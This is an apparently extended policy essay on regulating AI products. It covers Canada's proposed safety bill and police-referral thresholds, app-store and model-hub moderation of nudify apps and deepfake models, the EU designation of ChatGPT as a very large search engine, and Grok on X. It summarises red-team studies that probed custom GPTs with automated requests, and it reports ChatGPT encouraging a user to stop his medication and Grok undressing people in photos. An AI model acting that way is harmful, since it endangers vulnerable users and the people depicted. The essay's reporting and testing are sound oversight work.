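One clause lets the Commission make binding regulations on how operators must "address situations" in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and a determined regulator might try to read a duty to call the police into those words. The drafters probably did not intend this, because they dealt with compulsory reporting elsewhere, by requiring the minister to start a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect. That review must end with a recommendation on whether to make reporting compulsory.

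The bill does require each operator to file a digital safety plan, a kind of risk assessment, with the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan must describe any criteria the operator uses to decide when to notify the police, give the number of notifications, and name the police forces that received them. The operator would tell the Commission the circumstances of each notification but leave them out of the public version, along with anything that could prejudice a criminal investigation.

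These disclosures would let Canadians compare OpenAI's threshold with those of its competitors, which they cannot do now. But the disclosures would not show how accurate the referrals were, so if a company reported 1,072 notifications, no one would learn whether 72 or 700 of them concerned real danger. The Commission could require more disclosure by regulation, and the minister's review must include an analysis of how well the companies' measures work, but that review could be years away.

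The cabinet would appoint three to five full-time members to the Commission for renewable terms of up to five years. The Commission could summon witnesses, demand documents, send inspectors and issue orders that a court would enforce. It could impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking the act or its regulations, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A court could fine an operator that defies an order up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

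The House began debating the bill at second reading on October 21. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), the heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16. By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument so far has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hatred.

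### Would penalties make companies report too much?

Civil-liberties critics worry that fines make companies too cautious, at their users' expense. MediaPolicy.ca describes the concern that platforms facing multimillion-dollar fines over hate speech have a reason to delete lawful posts. A company that could be fined for not alerting the police would likewise have a reason to report users who pose no threat.

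A company weighing only its own costs would refer an account to the police when its expected cost from missing a planner exceeds its expected cost from a false referral. Most of the harm of a false referral falls on the user, who may never find out who made it, while missing a planner can bring the company lawsuits, hearings and months of terrible publicity. If missing a planner costs the company 2,000 times as much as a false referral, it would refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a planner. In the invented example, telling reviewers to refer more readily refers about 300 more innocent people to the police for each extra planner. The company would gain from that change even if the figure were several times higher.

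Real companies also want users to trust them, which gives them an opposing incentive. Still, people who expect the police to read their chats may stop confiding in a chatbot, including people it might have directed to help.

The best reply is that the bill attaches no penalty to a failure to report. Its fines apply to breaches of the act, its regulations or the Commission's orders, but not to breaches of the guidelines on calling the police. Before issuing those guidelines, the Commission would have to consult the police and the Privacy Commissioner, and take privacy and freedom of expression into account. If it rejected a recommendation, it would have to explain why to the Privacy Commissioner. Clear guidelines could even reduce reporting, because a company could cite them when it decides not to call.

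The pressure to over-report exists even without the bill. OpenAI loosened its threshold when no Canadian law required it to, and 37 private claims and a provincial one now give it reason to loosen it further. If the company started referring ten times as many people, the public would find out under the bill but not under the current arrangement.

The reply is weaker on what happens after the guidelines appear. Lawyers for a future victim would surely cite them as the standard for a careful company, so a company that ignored the voluntary guidelines could face a financial penalty in court. Much also depends on a regulator that does not exist yet. In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and the Commission (Geist, 2026). The digital-rights group OpenMedia asked the committee to make the Commission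 more independent and to build rights protections into the safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

So the objection has limited force against the current bill but much more against compulsory reporting, which the minister's review might recommend. Before making reporting compulsory, Parliament could require companies and police to publish how many referrals led officers to find a real threat. Without that figure, a company that reports too many people would look the same as one that is unusually good at finding dangerous ones.

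## Stores and hosting sites that carry other people's AI

OpenAI could close Van Rootselaar's account because it ran the chatbot she was using. Many other AI products come from small developers, who are too numerous for a regulator to watch. But most of them reach the public through a few platforms, which already have rules and can remove products that break them. Several teams have tested how well the platforms enforce those rules and found enforcement poor, though some of the failures look easy to fix.

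### How a platform checks its builders

The first check is entry review, in which a person or a program compares a product with the platform's rules before the public can get it. Entry review catches products whose names or descriptions show that they break the rules. It is less effective against a builder who follows the rules during the review and changes the product afterwards.

Software can continue to scan descriptions, sample images and files for signs of trouble after publication. This costs little per item but produces many mistakes where context matters. User reports add information about what a product actually does, though victims often can't tell which product to report.

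A platform that finds a violation can remove the product or ban the builder. However, a banned builder can open another account, a problem OpenAI also found when banning its own users.

What these checks can achieve depends on what the builder hands over.

| Platform | What the builder supplies | What the platform can inspect | Where the AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Store | Instructions, documents and links to other services | The instructions, the documents and how the chatbot behaves | OpenAI's machines |
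| Hugging Face and Civitai | A model, usually with a description and samples | The files, but not everything the model could produce | The site's machines, or anyone's after a download |
| Apple's App Store and Google Play | An app | The app and its listing, but often not the model behind it | Often the builder's server |

### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI should have the easiest job overseeing its store, because builders don't retrain the model. A custom GPT is ChatGPT with a builder's instructions and sometimes added documents or a connection to another service. When the store was new, any paying ChatGPT user could make and list a custom GPT, according to *A Report Exposes Policy Violations in OpenAI's GPT Store*, and OpenAI used automated and manual checks before publication.

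Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested whether chatbots in the store obeyed three of OpenAI's rules, which banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, academic dishonesty or compromising other people's privacy. Their software searched the store for related words, such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking", and found 821 chatbots, of which it successfully tested 782. GPT-4o read each listing and wrote five direct requests to test the relevant rule. The software typed these into the ordinary ChatGPT website. GPT-4o then judged the answers, and a chatbot failed if even one broke the rule.

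By that standard, 459 of the 782 chatbots (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for the romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for the academic ones and 7.4% for the cybersecurity ones.

These figures don't describe the whole store, because the researchers searched where they expected to find violations. Their romance rule was also stricter than OpenAI's because it counted any romantic role-play, though a chatbot that turns up in a search for "girlfriend" is probably dedicated to romance. GPT-4o seems to have judged direct requests accurately. Compared with a person's labels for 40 answers, it scored 0.975 out of 1 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses.

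Answers to requests framed as fiction were much harder to judge. Three of the researchers labelled them, and their agreement was 0.126 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the team left those requests out of the main test. If trained people with a written standard can't agree on whether a fictional answer breaks a rule, a store's reviewers will struggle too.

The researchers were able to put the same requests to GPT-4, without any builder's instructions, for 688 of the chatbots. Of these, 382 had failed the original test, and GPT-4 failed on the same requests in 348 of those cases. One widely used custom GPT, which advertised only document search and summaries, wrote a complete university essay when asked. Removing it would have done little for academic honesty, because plain ChatGPT would probably have written the essay too. OpenAI would have had to change the model or the rule.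 Removal makes more sense for some of the romantic chatbots, whose builders had given them a lover's persona or added links to outside companion services.

The test cost $10.06, or just over a cent per chatbot. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a human moderator's time would cost about $1.25. Cost therefore can't explain why OpenAI had not found these chatbots itself. When the researchers sent the company their evidence, it expressed interest five days later and asked them to report each chatbot separately through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the reported chatbots were gone.

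### "Nudify" apps in the Apple and Google stores

Google Play's rules ban apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke. Apple's App Store bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". In January 2026, while fake images from xAI's Grok were in the news, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, checked whether the two stores were enforcing these rules. It searched for apps using terms such as "nudify", added others from a list that CNBC had shared, and tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

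The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identifies 64 apps that could show a clothed woman naked or in very little clothing. Google Play carried 55 of them and Apple's store carried 47, with 38 in both. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to an analytics firm. The downloads are a poor measure of abuse, because many of the apps were general photo and video tools and most of their users may never have used them to undress anyone in an image.

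Apple and Google take up to 30% of sales made inside an app, so they were profiting from the apps, as the project points out. But their share of the $117 million would be at most about $35 million, spread over the apps' lifetimes and divided between two of the world's richest companies, so neglect seems a more likely explanation than greed.

After the Tech Transparency Project and CNBC contacted them, Apple said it had removed 28 apps and warned other developers, and Google removed 31. In April the project checked the stores again for *Dangerous by Design*. Its researchers opened new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the first ten apps that each search returned. Of the apps tested, 18 of 46 in Apple's store and 20 of 49 on Google Play could digitally undress a woman. Three of the Apple searches began with an advertisement for such an app, and both stores' autocomplete suggested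 searches that led to more. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven.

The January and April counts can't show whether the problem shrank, because the project searched differently each time. Some evidence suggests that app developers respond to pressure. In April, two apps from the January list would no longer produce a nude, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. The project considers those pictures violations too, but one company replied that swimwear is not sexual content.

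Another builder, in Tokyo, had an app that sent users' pictures to Grok. The builder said it had "no idea" that Grok would produce such extreme images, and it tightened the app's settings after hearing from the project. Grok's own app refused the same kind of request when the project tested it. A store can therefore learn little about other products that use the same model from the safeguards in the developer's own product.

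Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found an even higher failure rate when they tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. In June 2026, Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reported that 109 (70%) could make nonconsensual nudes and that another 16 refused only some attempts. These apps are hard to judge from their descriptions because the same function can make a harmless joke or a fake nude, depending on the pictures the user supplies.

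Apps that rely on a model on the builder's server are hard to review, because the builder can change the model after approval without sending the store a new version. But the watchdog found the apps with obvious search words and tested only their free features. Apple and Google have far more staff and could run the same searches every month without looking at any user's photographs.

The stores also have some power over large developers. Apple threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes, according to a letter described in an NBC News article cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Even a famous app would lose many of its users if it were removed, but Apple and Google decide when to threaten removal.

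### Why models are harder to moderate than posts

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, trained an open-weight language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and extremism. He deployed the resulting chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive at first suggested keeping the model available with more warnings and without the online demonstration, but staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers might have used this one to study or detect hate speech.

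*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) uses the episode to explain why moderation is harder for sites like Hugging Face than for social networks. A moderator reviewing a post can read all of it. A model can also contain content, because it may memorise and repeat some of its training data, but people use it mainly to produce new material, which nobody can review in advance.

Gorwa and Veale suggest that a moderator could judge a model by its intended, realised or potential uses. Intended use is the easiest to assess because it usually appears in the title and description, but an uploader can write a bland description. Judging realised use requires evidence of what people did with the model elsewhere, and by then somebody may have been hurt. A standard based on potential use would catch more models before they did harm, but it could also rule out almost any capable image model,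 because a model that can draw people well can probably draw a particular person in a humiliating scene.

Hugging Face has partly relied on licences, the conditions that a model's makers attach to its use. In 2023 it removed a model that made audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, because the licence for an underlying project banned political activities. The company later said that the rightsholder had asked for the removal. The licence led to the removal even though such audio would count as lawful satire in many countries.

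The paper proposes standard "evidence packs", forms that set out what a complainant must show about a model's abilities or misuse. These would help a small site deal with serious complaints, but a victim would probably need an expert to fill one in.

### Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face

Civitai is a site where people share models for making images. Most of its models of real people are small add-on files that adjust an existing image model so that it reliably draws one person. Some uploaders needed only about 20 photographs to make one, and an online tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

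*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that Civitai's users had tagged "Celebrity" by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 models from two popular families on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,000 of these depicted real people, with nearly 1,900 on Civitai and almost 200 on Hugging Face. Of the models depicting real people, 96% depicted women.

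For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so their figures count models that could imitate a real person, regardless of how people used them. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, since Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

Civitai's rules at the time show the difficulty Gorwa and Veale describe. The site restricted which pictures of real people users could post, but did not clearly ban models that could make the forbidden pictures, so someone could upload such a model and stay within the rules by choosing modest sample pictures. Hugging Face had a stricter policy, which banned content published without the consent of the people represented, but the researchers found no mention of consent on any model page they examined there.

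Civitai enforced its rules better where children were concerned. The study found no models designed to make photorealistic images of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, so it evidently could screen models as well as pictures when it chose to. Banning accounts might also have slowed the supply of deepfake models, since one account had uploaded 975 of them, though it would have done less about the 1,397 accounts that had uploaded only one.

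### What payment firms did to Civitai

Civitai changed its policy on real people in 2025, when it was losing its ability to take card payments. The technology news site 404 Media had reported for some time that people were using Civitai to make nonconsensual pornography. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, pressure from payment firms first led Civitai to ban several kinds of sexual content. Civitai also stopped letting uploaders earn money from real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find.

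Despite those steps, Civitai lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site told users that from May 23 they could not buy memberships or the on-site currency that paid for images. On May 22, in *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removal that week.

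404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that, besides the payment firms' demand, the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act three days before the announcement. But the Act gave platforms a year to set up removal procedures, while Civitai had to meet the payment firms' demand within days.

Speed is the main advantage of enforcement by payment firms. They can threaten a site's whole income at once, without winning a court case or proving what any model has done. For a woman who was the subject of one of these models, a fast and overbroad ban was probably better than a careful process that left the model up for another year.

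The ban covered any depiction of a real person, however tame, so it also removed material that no law on intimate images would restrict. The payment firms didn't have to publish their reasoning or hear an appeal from the uploaders. GitHub, the software-hosting site, handled a comparable dispute more openly. After a music industry group persuaded it to remove a popular video-downloading program, it restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such demands.

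Payment firms are also inconsistent protectors of victims. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that in 2023 Stripe was refusing to serve sex workers while processing payments for sites that people used to make pornography of others without consent. More recently, Fansly, a site where many creators sell adult content, effectively banned furries, whose art and costumes feature human-like animals. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly blamed payment firms for treating some of this material as simulated bestiality. Payment firms act to limit their own legal and reputational risks, and in Civitai's case this happened to serve the interests of the women depicted in the models.

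Civitai's users also had time to save what they wanted. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face in an organised effort to preserve them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai hosted 34,439 such models at the end of 2024, so the ban probably made most of them harder to find. Nobody knows how many copies remained on private computers.

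### What remains after the download

Suppose the man who altered his colleague's photograph had downloaded an open-weight image model instead of opening an app. He could then disconnect his computer from the internet and make as many pictures as he liked. The developer would receive no prompts, and the hosting site would record only that someone had downloaded a file. If the model came with a safety filter as a separate piece of code, he could delete it. This is why Hawkins and colleagues could count downloads but not the images people made.

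Deleting a model from a hosting site does not remove the copies people already have. Meta at first gave its LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, but someone soon put it on BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another and no central host can remove them.

Hosts can still make a model harder for new users to get by deleting it, hiding it from search results, or requiring people to log in, accept a contract and give their contact details. Gorwa and Veale doubt that these requirements achieve much, since the sites don't verify the contact details. Hugging Face's staff considered restricting the 4chan model to researchers but could not find a way to ensure that people used it only for research.

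A hosting site has more control when it runs the model for the user. Both Civitai and Hugging Face have let people try models in a web browser, without needing a powerful computer. The prompts then pass through machines that the site owns or rents, so it can filter requests, keep logs or switch the feature off. These controls won't stop a determined person who knows how to run the model at home, but they may well stop someone acting on impulse.

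People can also run models on computers rented from a cloud company, which knows who is paying and can close the account if it learns of abuse. Hugging Face could disable the buttons that send a model to Amazon's or Microsoft's machines. But a company that rents out a bare machine doesn't normally inspect what its customer generates, unlike AWS when it runs a model through Bedrock. Controlling rented computing is less effective for image models, which run on a good home graphics card, than for the largest open-weight language models, which need much more memory.

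Open-weight models put a firm limit on monitoring, but platforms still matter because many people prefer an app that works immediately to a model they have to install. Apple and Google can remove such an app from their stores even when its builder uses an open-weight model.

The law has been slower to treat model-hosting sites as important. Gorwa and Veale point out that GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly EU users in August 2023, far below the threshold for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. Counting users makes less sense for a hosting site than for a social network, where the people at risk are mostly users. One person can download a model from a hosting site and use it to make pictures of people who have never heard of the site.

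## ChatGPT under the European Union's rules for very large services

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly EU users, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature. Before the designation, the category contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

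The Commission relies on companies' own user counts, and OpenAI's are rising. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, updated since the designation, gives a figure of 185.6 million users for the six months to September 30, 2026, 54% more than a year earlier. The page has no details of how OpenAI will assess ChatGPT's risks. That assessment isn't due yet, because the new duties apply only from about the end of December. For now, the evidence on how well these rules work comes from the social networks, marketplaces and search engines that have been subject to them since 2023.

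### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the Act requires each designated service to assess its systemic risks every year. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to health, children and physical and mental well-being, including gender-based violence. The company must consider how the service's design, its algorithms and the way people use it contribute to each. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes a clause that also requires the company to keep its supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request.

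The company must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that this could be more work for AI companies, whose products change quickly. OpenAI launched three models in September 2026 alone, and under the new duties it would have had to decide whether each one needed a fresh assessment. Laureline Lemoine of the consultancy AWO warned that companies that don't plan for these assessments might release new features more slowly in Europe (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*).

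Under Article 35, the company must then reduce the risks with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". For instance, if OpenAI found that ChatGPT often gave voters the wrong polling date, it might add a link to the electoral authority's website to every answer about polling dates.

Article 37 requires the company to pay for an outside audit once a year. The auditor must assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the company complies. Accountants use that phrase for high but not absolute confidence, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) discusses the standard. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable.

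Under Article 40, the Commission and the national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, can demand data from the company to check compliance. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on the service.

Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment and audit report, though it may black out confidential information if it gives the Commission its reasons. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

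Risk assessments are slow to appear because services can wait until three months after the audit to publish them. The Commission received the first risk assessment from X, formerly Twitter, in September 2023, and X published a redacted version on November 27, 2024, the last day allowed. Before then, a journalist asked the Commission for the document, and the Commission refused without examining whether it could release part of it. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* called this maladministration.

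The first services to come under the Act had up to 16 months after designation to complete an audit, according to the news site EU Reporter. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would be due around the end of 2027. The public might not see OpenAI's first risk assessment until about March 2028, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models the assessment covers.

### Is a service that writes answers a search engine?

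Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Act's full definition of an online search engine. It is "an intermediary service that allows users to input queries" to search "in principle, all websites" on any subject, and it "returns results in any format" in which users can find the information they asked for.

The Commission's best argument is the phrase "in any format" in the definition. ChatGPT's search feature looks things up on the web and writes an answer with links, and the definition does not require a list of links. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) add that people can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. They also cite a passage in the AI Act's preamble under which a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer can be a way of providing a search engine. Google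 and Bing now put AI-written summaries above their links, so a definition that excluded written answers would soon fit Google badly too.

ChatGPT does not fit easily into the Act's category of "intermediary". Mast (2026) acknowledges in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for services that carry other people's content, and a chatbot also produces its own. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted by Jahangir, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the Act's three types of intermediary, which are services that only transmit information, store it briefly to speed up transmission, or host it at a user's request. Barata also objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

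Lorente and Gardhouse answer that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' prompts, which people rely on when they return to an old conversation. That argument seems weak, since most online services store what people type. But Barata's first objection would also apply to Google, because the Act never clearly assigns search engines to one of the three types, even though it plainly regulates them. Mast finds the designation defensible, which seems right at least for the search feature, and expects other chatbots that search the web to be designated once they have enough users.

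A court may disagree. Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations before the EU courts. When Mast commented on September 2, the Commission had published only a press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, and not its decision on ChatGPT. In the release, the Commission reasoned in two sentences that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

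### The view that ChatGPT is partly a platform

Lorente and Gardhouse would have gone further and treated ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine and platform. Under the Act, a platform stores information at a user's request and spreads it to the public. The custom GPTs in OpenAI's store usually meet that definition because any registered user can find and open them, but private conversations don't. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the custom GPTs have 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the Commission could not easily have designated the store separately. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore want OpenAI's risk assessment of ChatGPT as a search engine to cover the store too. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, more than half of the selected chatbots broke OpenAI's rules, which suggests that the store does have risks to assess.

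Labelling ChatGPT a platform might have had a drawback. Platform law generally includes a "safe harbour", which protects a company from liability for content because its users supplied it. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the label would have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's material. The worry is reasonable, but a label confined to custom GPTs could have covered what their builders supply and excluded the answers, which Lorente and Gardhouse themselves accept are not hosted content.

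### Conversations that never search the web

Most public concern about chatbots is about what they say in long conversations. Lorente and Gardhouse recount a *New York Times* investigation into a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his medication and take more ketamine. This kind of harm has little to do with a search engine's usual faults, such as ranking a bad website too high.

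The designation may not cover such conversations. For example, Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they go on to discuss whom to vote for. It is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's use the Act would cover. Lorente and Gardhouse report that 46% of prompts trigger a search, but the source they cite appears to be a 2023 *Forbes* column on company culture, published before the search feature existed.

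In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that Article 34 could cover ordinary chat. The article applies to risks from a service "and its related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one. In its press release, the Commission also claims powers over "any related system", though only "where applicable".

This argument is strong when applied to the model itself. The same model writes ChatGPT's answers with and without a web search, and ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. If the model tends to invent facts about candidates, OpenAI can hardly assess the search feature without examining that tendency.

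The case for applying these rules to ChatGPT is weaker for private conversations that don't involve looking anything up. The Commission has previously designated only parts of a product. It designated WhatsApp based on the number of people using Channels, its public broadcasting feature, and Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's chat function is likewise a separate, private service within the same app. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model rather than from another person.

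Lorente and Gardhouse make the bolder argument that even a model without web access is a kind of search engine, because it retrieves information absorbed from much of the internet. It would be odd to call that a search of all websites, since such a model can't find a page published this morning and, as they concede, its information can no longer be traced to particular sources.

Until the Commission or a court decides, OpenAI could focus its risk assessment on search and say little about companionship, delusions or violence. The Commission could reject that assessment as inadequate, since the Digital Services Act's list of risks includes both mental well-being and public security. The AI Act's separate duties on models don't fully fill the gap because, as Mast says, they are better suited to risks in the model than to risks from how people use a service built on it.

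### How the first audits worked

Large accounting firms carried out most of the first round of audits in 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) by the DSA Observatory, a research project that follows the Act. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of these firms already had other business with the platforms. The European Commission's rules require auditors to be independent and free of conflicts of interest, but do not exclude a firm for having audited the same company's accounts.

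Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so this arrangement isn't unusual. But those auditors have detailed standards for deciding whether a company has overstated its revenue, and nothing comparable exists for deciding whether Instagram has done enough for teenagers' mental health. The requirement that measures be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" leaves auditors to set their own standard. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, the audit firms' experience comes mainly from financial and sustainability reporting, which doesn't necessarily prepare them to judge a social network.

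The auditors produced hundreds of pages, many of them repetitive. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices. Critics had already questioned whether the platforms' own figures were reliable and complete, and checking those figures was one of the main reasons for having an auditor.

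X's first audit, by the smaller firm FTI Consulting, was an exception. FTI gave X negative opinions on both risk assessment and mitigation while the Commission was investigating X over the same duties. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) contrasts this with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry coalition. FTI's report is evidence that an auditor can be harsh on the company that pays it.

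X did not keep FTI for the second round of audits, while most services kept their auditors. X may have had other reasons for switching, but accounting firms could conclude that a critical audit may lose them a client. OpenAI will also be free to choose its own auditor, and it may find few with much experience of testing chatbots.

### What regulators did with the reports

The companies' first risk assessments mostly repeated what was already in their content policies and terms of service, according to Tech Policy Press. The assessments are also hard to compare. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) shows that Snapchat rated the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. Facebook put its risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them. Pinterest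 rated its remaining risk from illegal content as "low", but readers can't tell from these ratings which of the two services was safer.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must make sense of these documents and report each year on the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best practices for reducing them. The first report described illegal content on almost every kind of service, including material that sexualised children. It also described how recommender systems, the software that picks what people see, tend to promote harmful posts that hold users' attention. Scott (2025) observes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the regulators mostly recapped what companies and outside groups had told them, and still depended on the companies to flag problems.

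Watolla calls the overview a "descriptive compilation". It follows the Act's four groups of risks in order, but doesn't examine which are more common, on which services or in which countries. It lists safeguards without considering whether they work, and the Board declined to call any of them best practice, even though the Act requires it to identify best practices. Readers often can't tell which company or group a claim came from. These criticisms seem fair. Watolla also complains that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised, but the quoted sentence reads more naturally as a disclaimer that the Board was not saying which risks had materialised.

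The Board had some reason for caution. The Commission had open cases against Meta, TikTok and X, and praising a company's safeguards could have helped its lawyers. But as a result, the companies' descriptions of themselves went through an audit and a regulators' report without anyone telling the public which descriptions were true.

In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, the Chinese online marketplace, €200 million over its 2024 risk assessment, which relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had also failed to properly assess how its recommendations and influencer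 promotions might spread illegal products.

A regulator could check OpenAI's assessment in much the same way, by paying testers to hold thousands of conversations with ChatGPT and comparing the results with what OpenAI reported. This would not require reading real users' messages.

The Temu case also shows that enforcement can be slow. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and reached its decision two years after the designation. The Act sets no deadline for such decisions. The Commission has also fined X €120 million, partly over its public record of advertisements, and AliExpress €550 million. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot on X.

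Some people doubt that the Commission should enforce the rules, because it is a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which supported designating ChatGPT, reports that the US had imposed visa bans on EU officials involved in regulating technology and was preparing a trade investigation. The Commission might go easy on OpenAI to avoid tariffs, or be harder on it to look tough. The essay suggests that independent oversight could protect enforcement from this pressure. It also cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. OpenAI can probably afford that, and the threshold spares small companies until they grow.

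### Data for outside researchers

Researchers with access to a company's data could check its claims without waiting for the Commission. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group. In September 2026, the group was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

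Outsiders can study part of this question without Google's help. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users who saw an AI summary were roughly half as likely to click on a link to another website as those who didn't. But Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions, where people would have clicked on fewer links anyway. Researchers could use Google's internal records to help determine whether the summaries themselves reduce clicks, for example by comparing clicks on the same search with and without a summary.

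Few researchers have managed to use this route. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land. The figures don't show why, and eight applications in one country are too few to judge the system by. Still, the Board had named data access in its overview as one way to reduce regulators' dependence on the companies.

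ChatGPT will be harder to study than Google or a social network. Researchers can learn a good deal from public posts on X, but ChatGPT's conversations are private, so the right to use publicly accessible data will give them little beyond the custom GPTs in the store and whatever they get ChatGPT to write. To find out how often it encourages a delusion in real conversations, they will need vetted access, and OpenAI will be able to object on the grounds of its users' privacy and its own trade secrets. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that vetted access might even extend to training data or model weights where researchers need them to identify a systemic risk. Researchers would first have to persuade the Irish regulator that ordinary chat is part of the service the Commission designated.

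## Grok on X: when the developer and the platform are one business

In January 2026 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, also owned the social network X. Grok had its own account on X, where users could ask it to alter a picture and it would post the result publicly. One business, controlled by Elon Musk, therefore held the requests, the pictures, the accounts of the people who asked, the view counts and the victims' complaints. When someone alters a photograph with a small company's app and posts it on a social network, the developer and the network each hold only part of the record.

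People used Grok to undress women and children in photographs for more than a week before X restricted the feature. Because the same business runs Grok and X, this misuse should have been unusually easy to notice and stop.

### Eleven days of altered photographs

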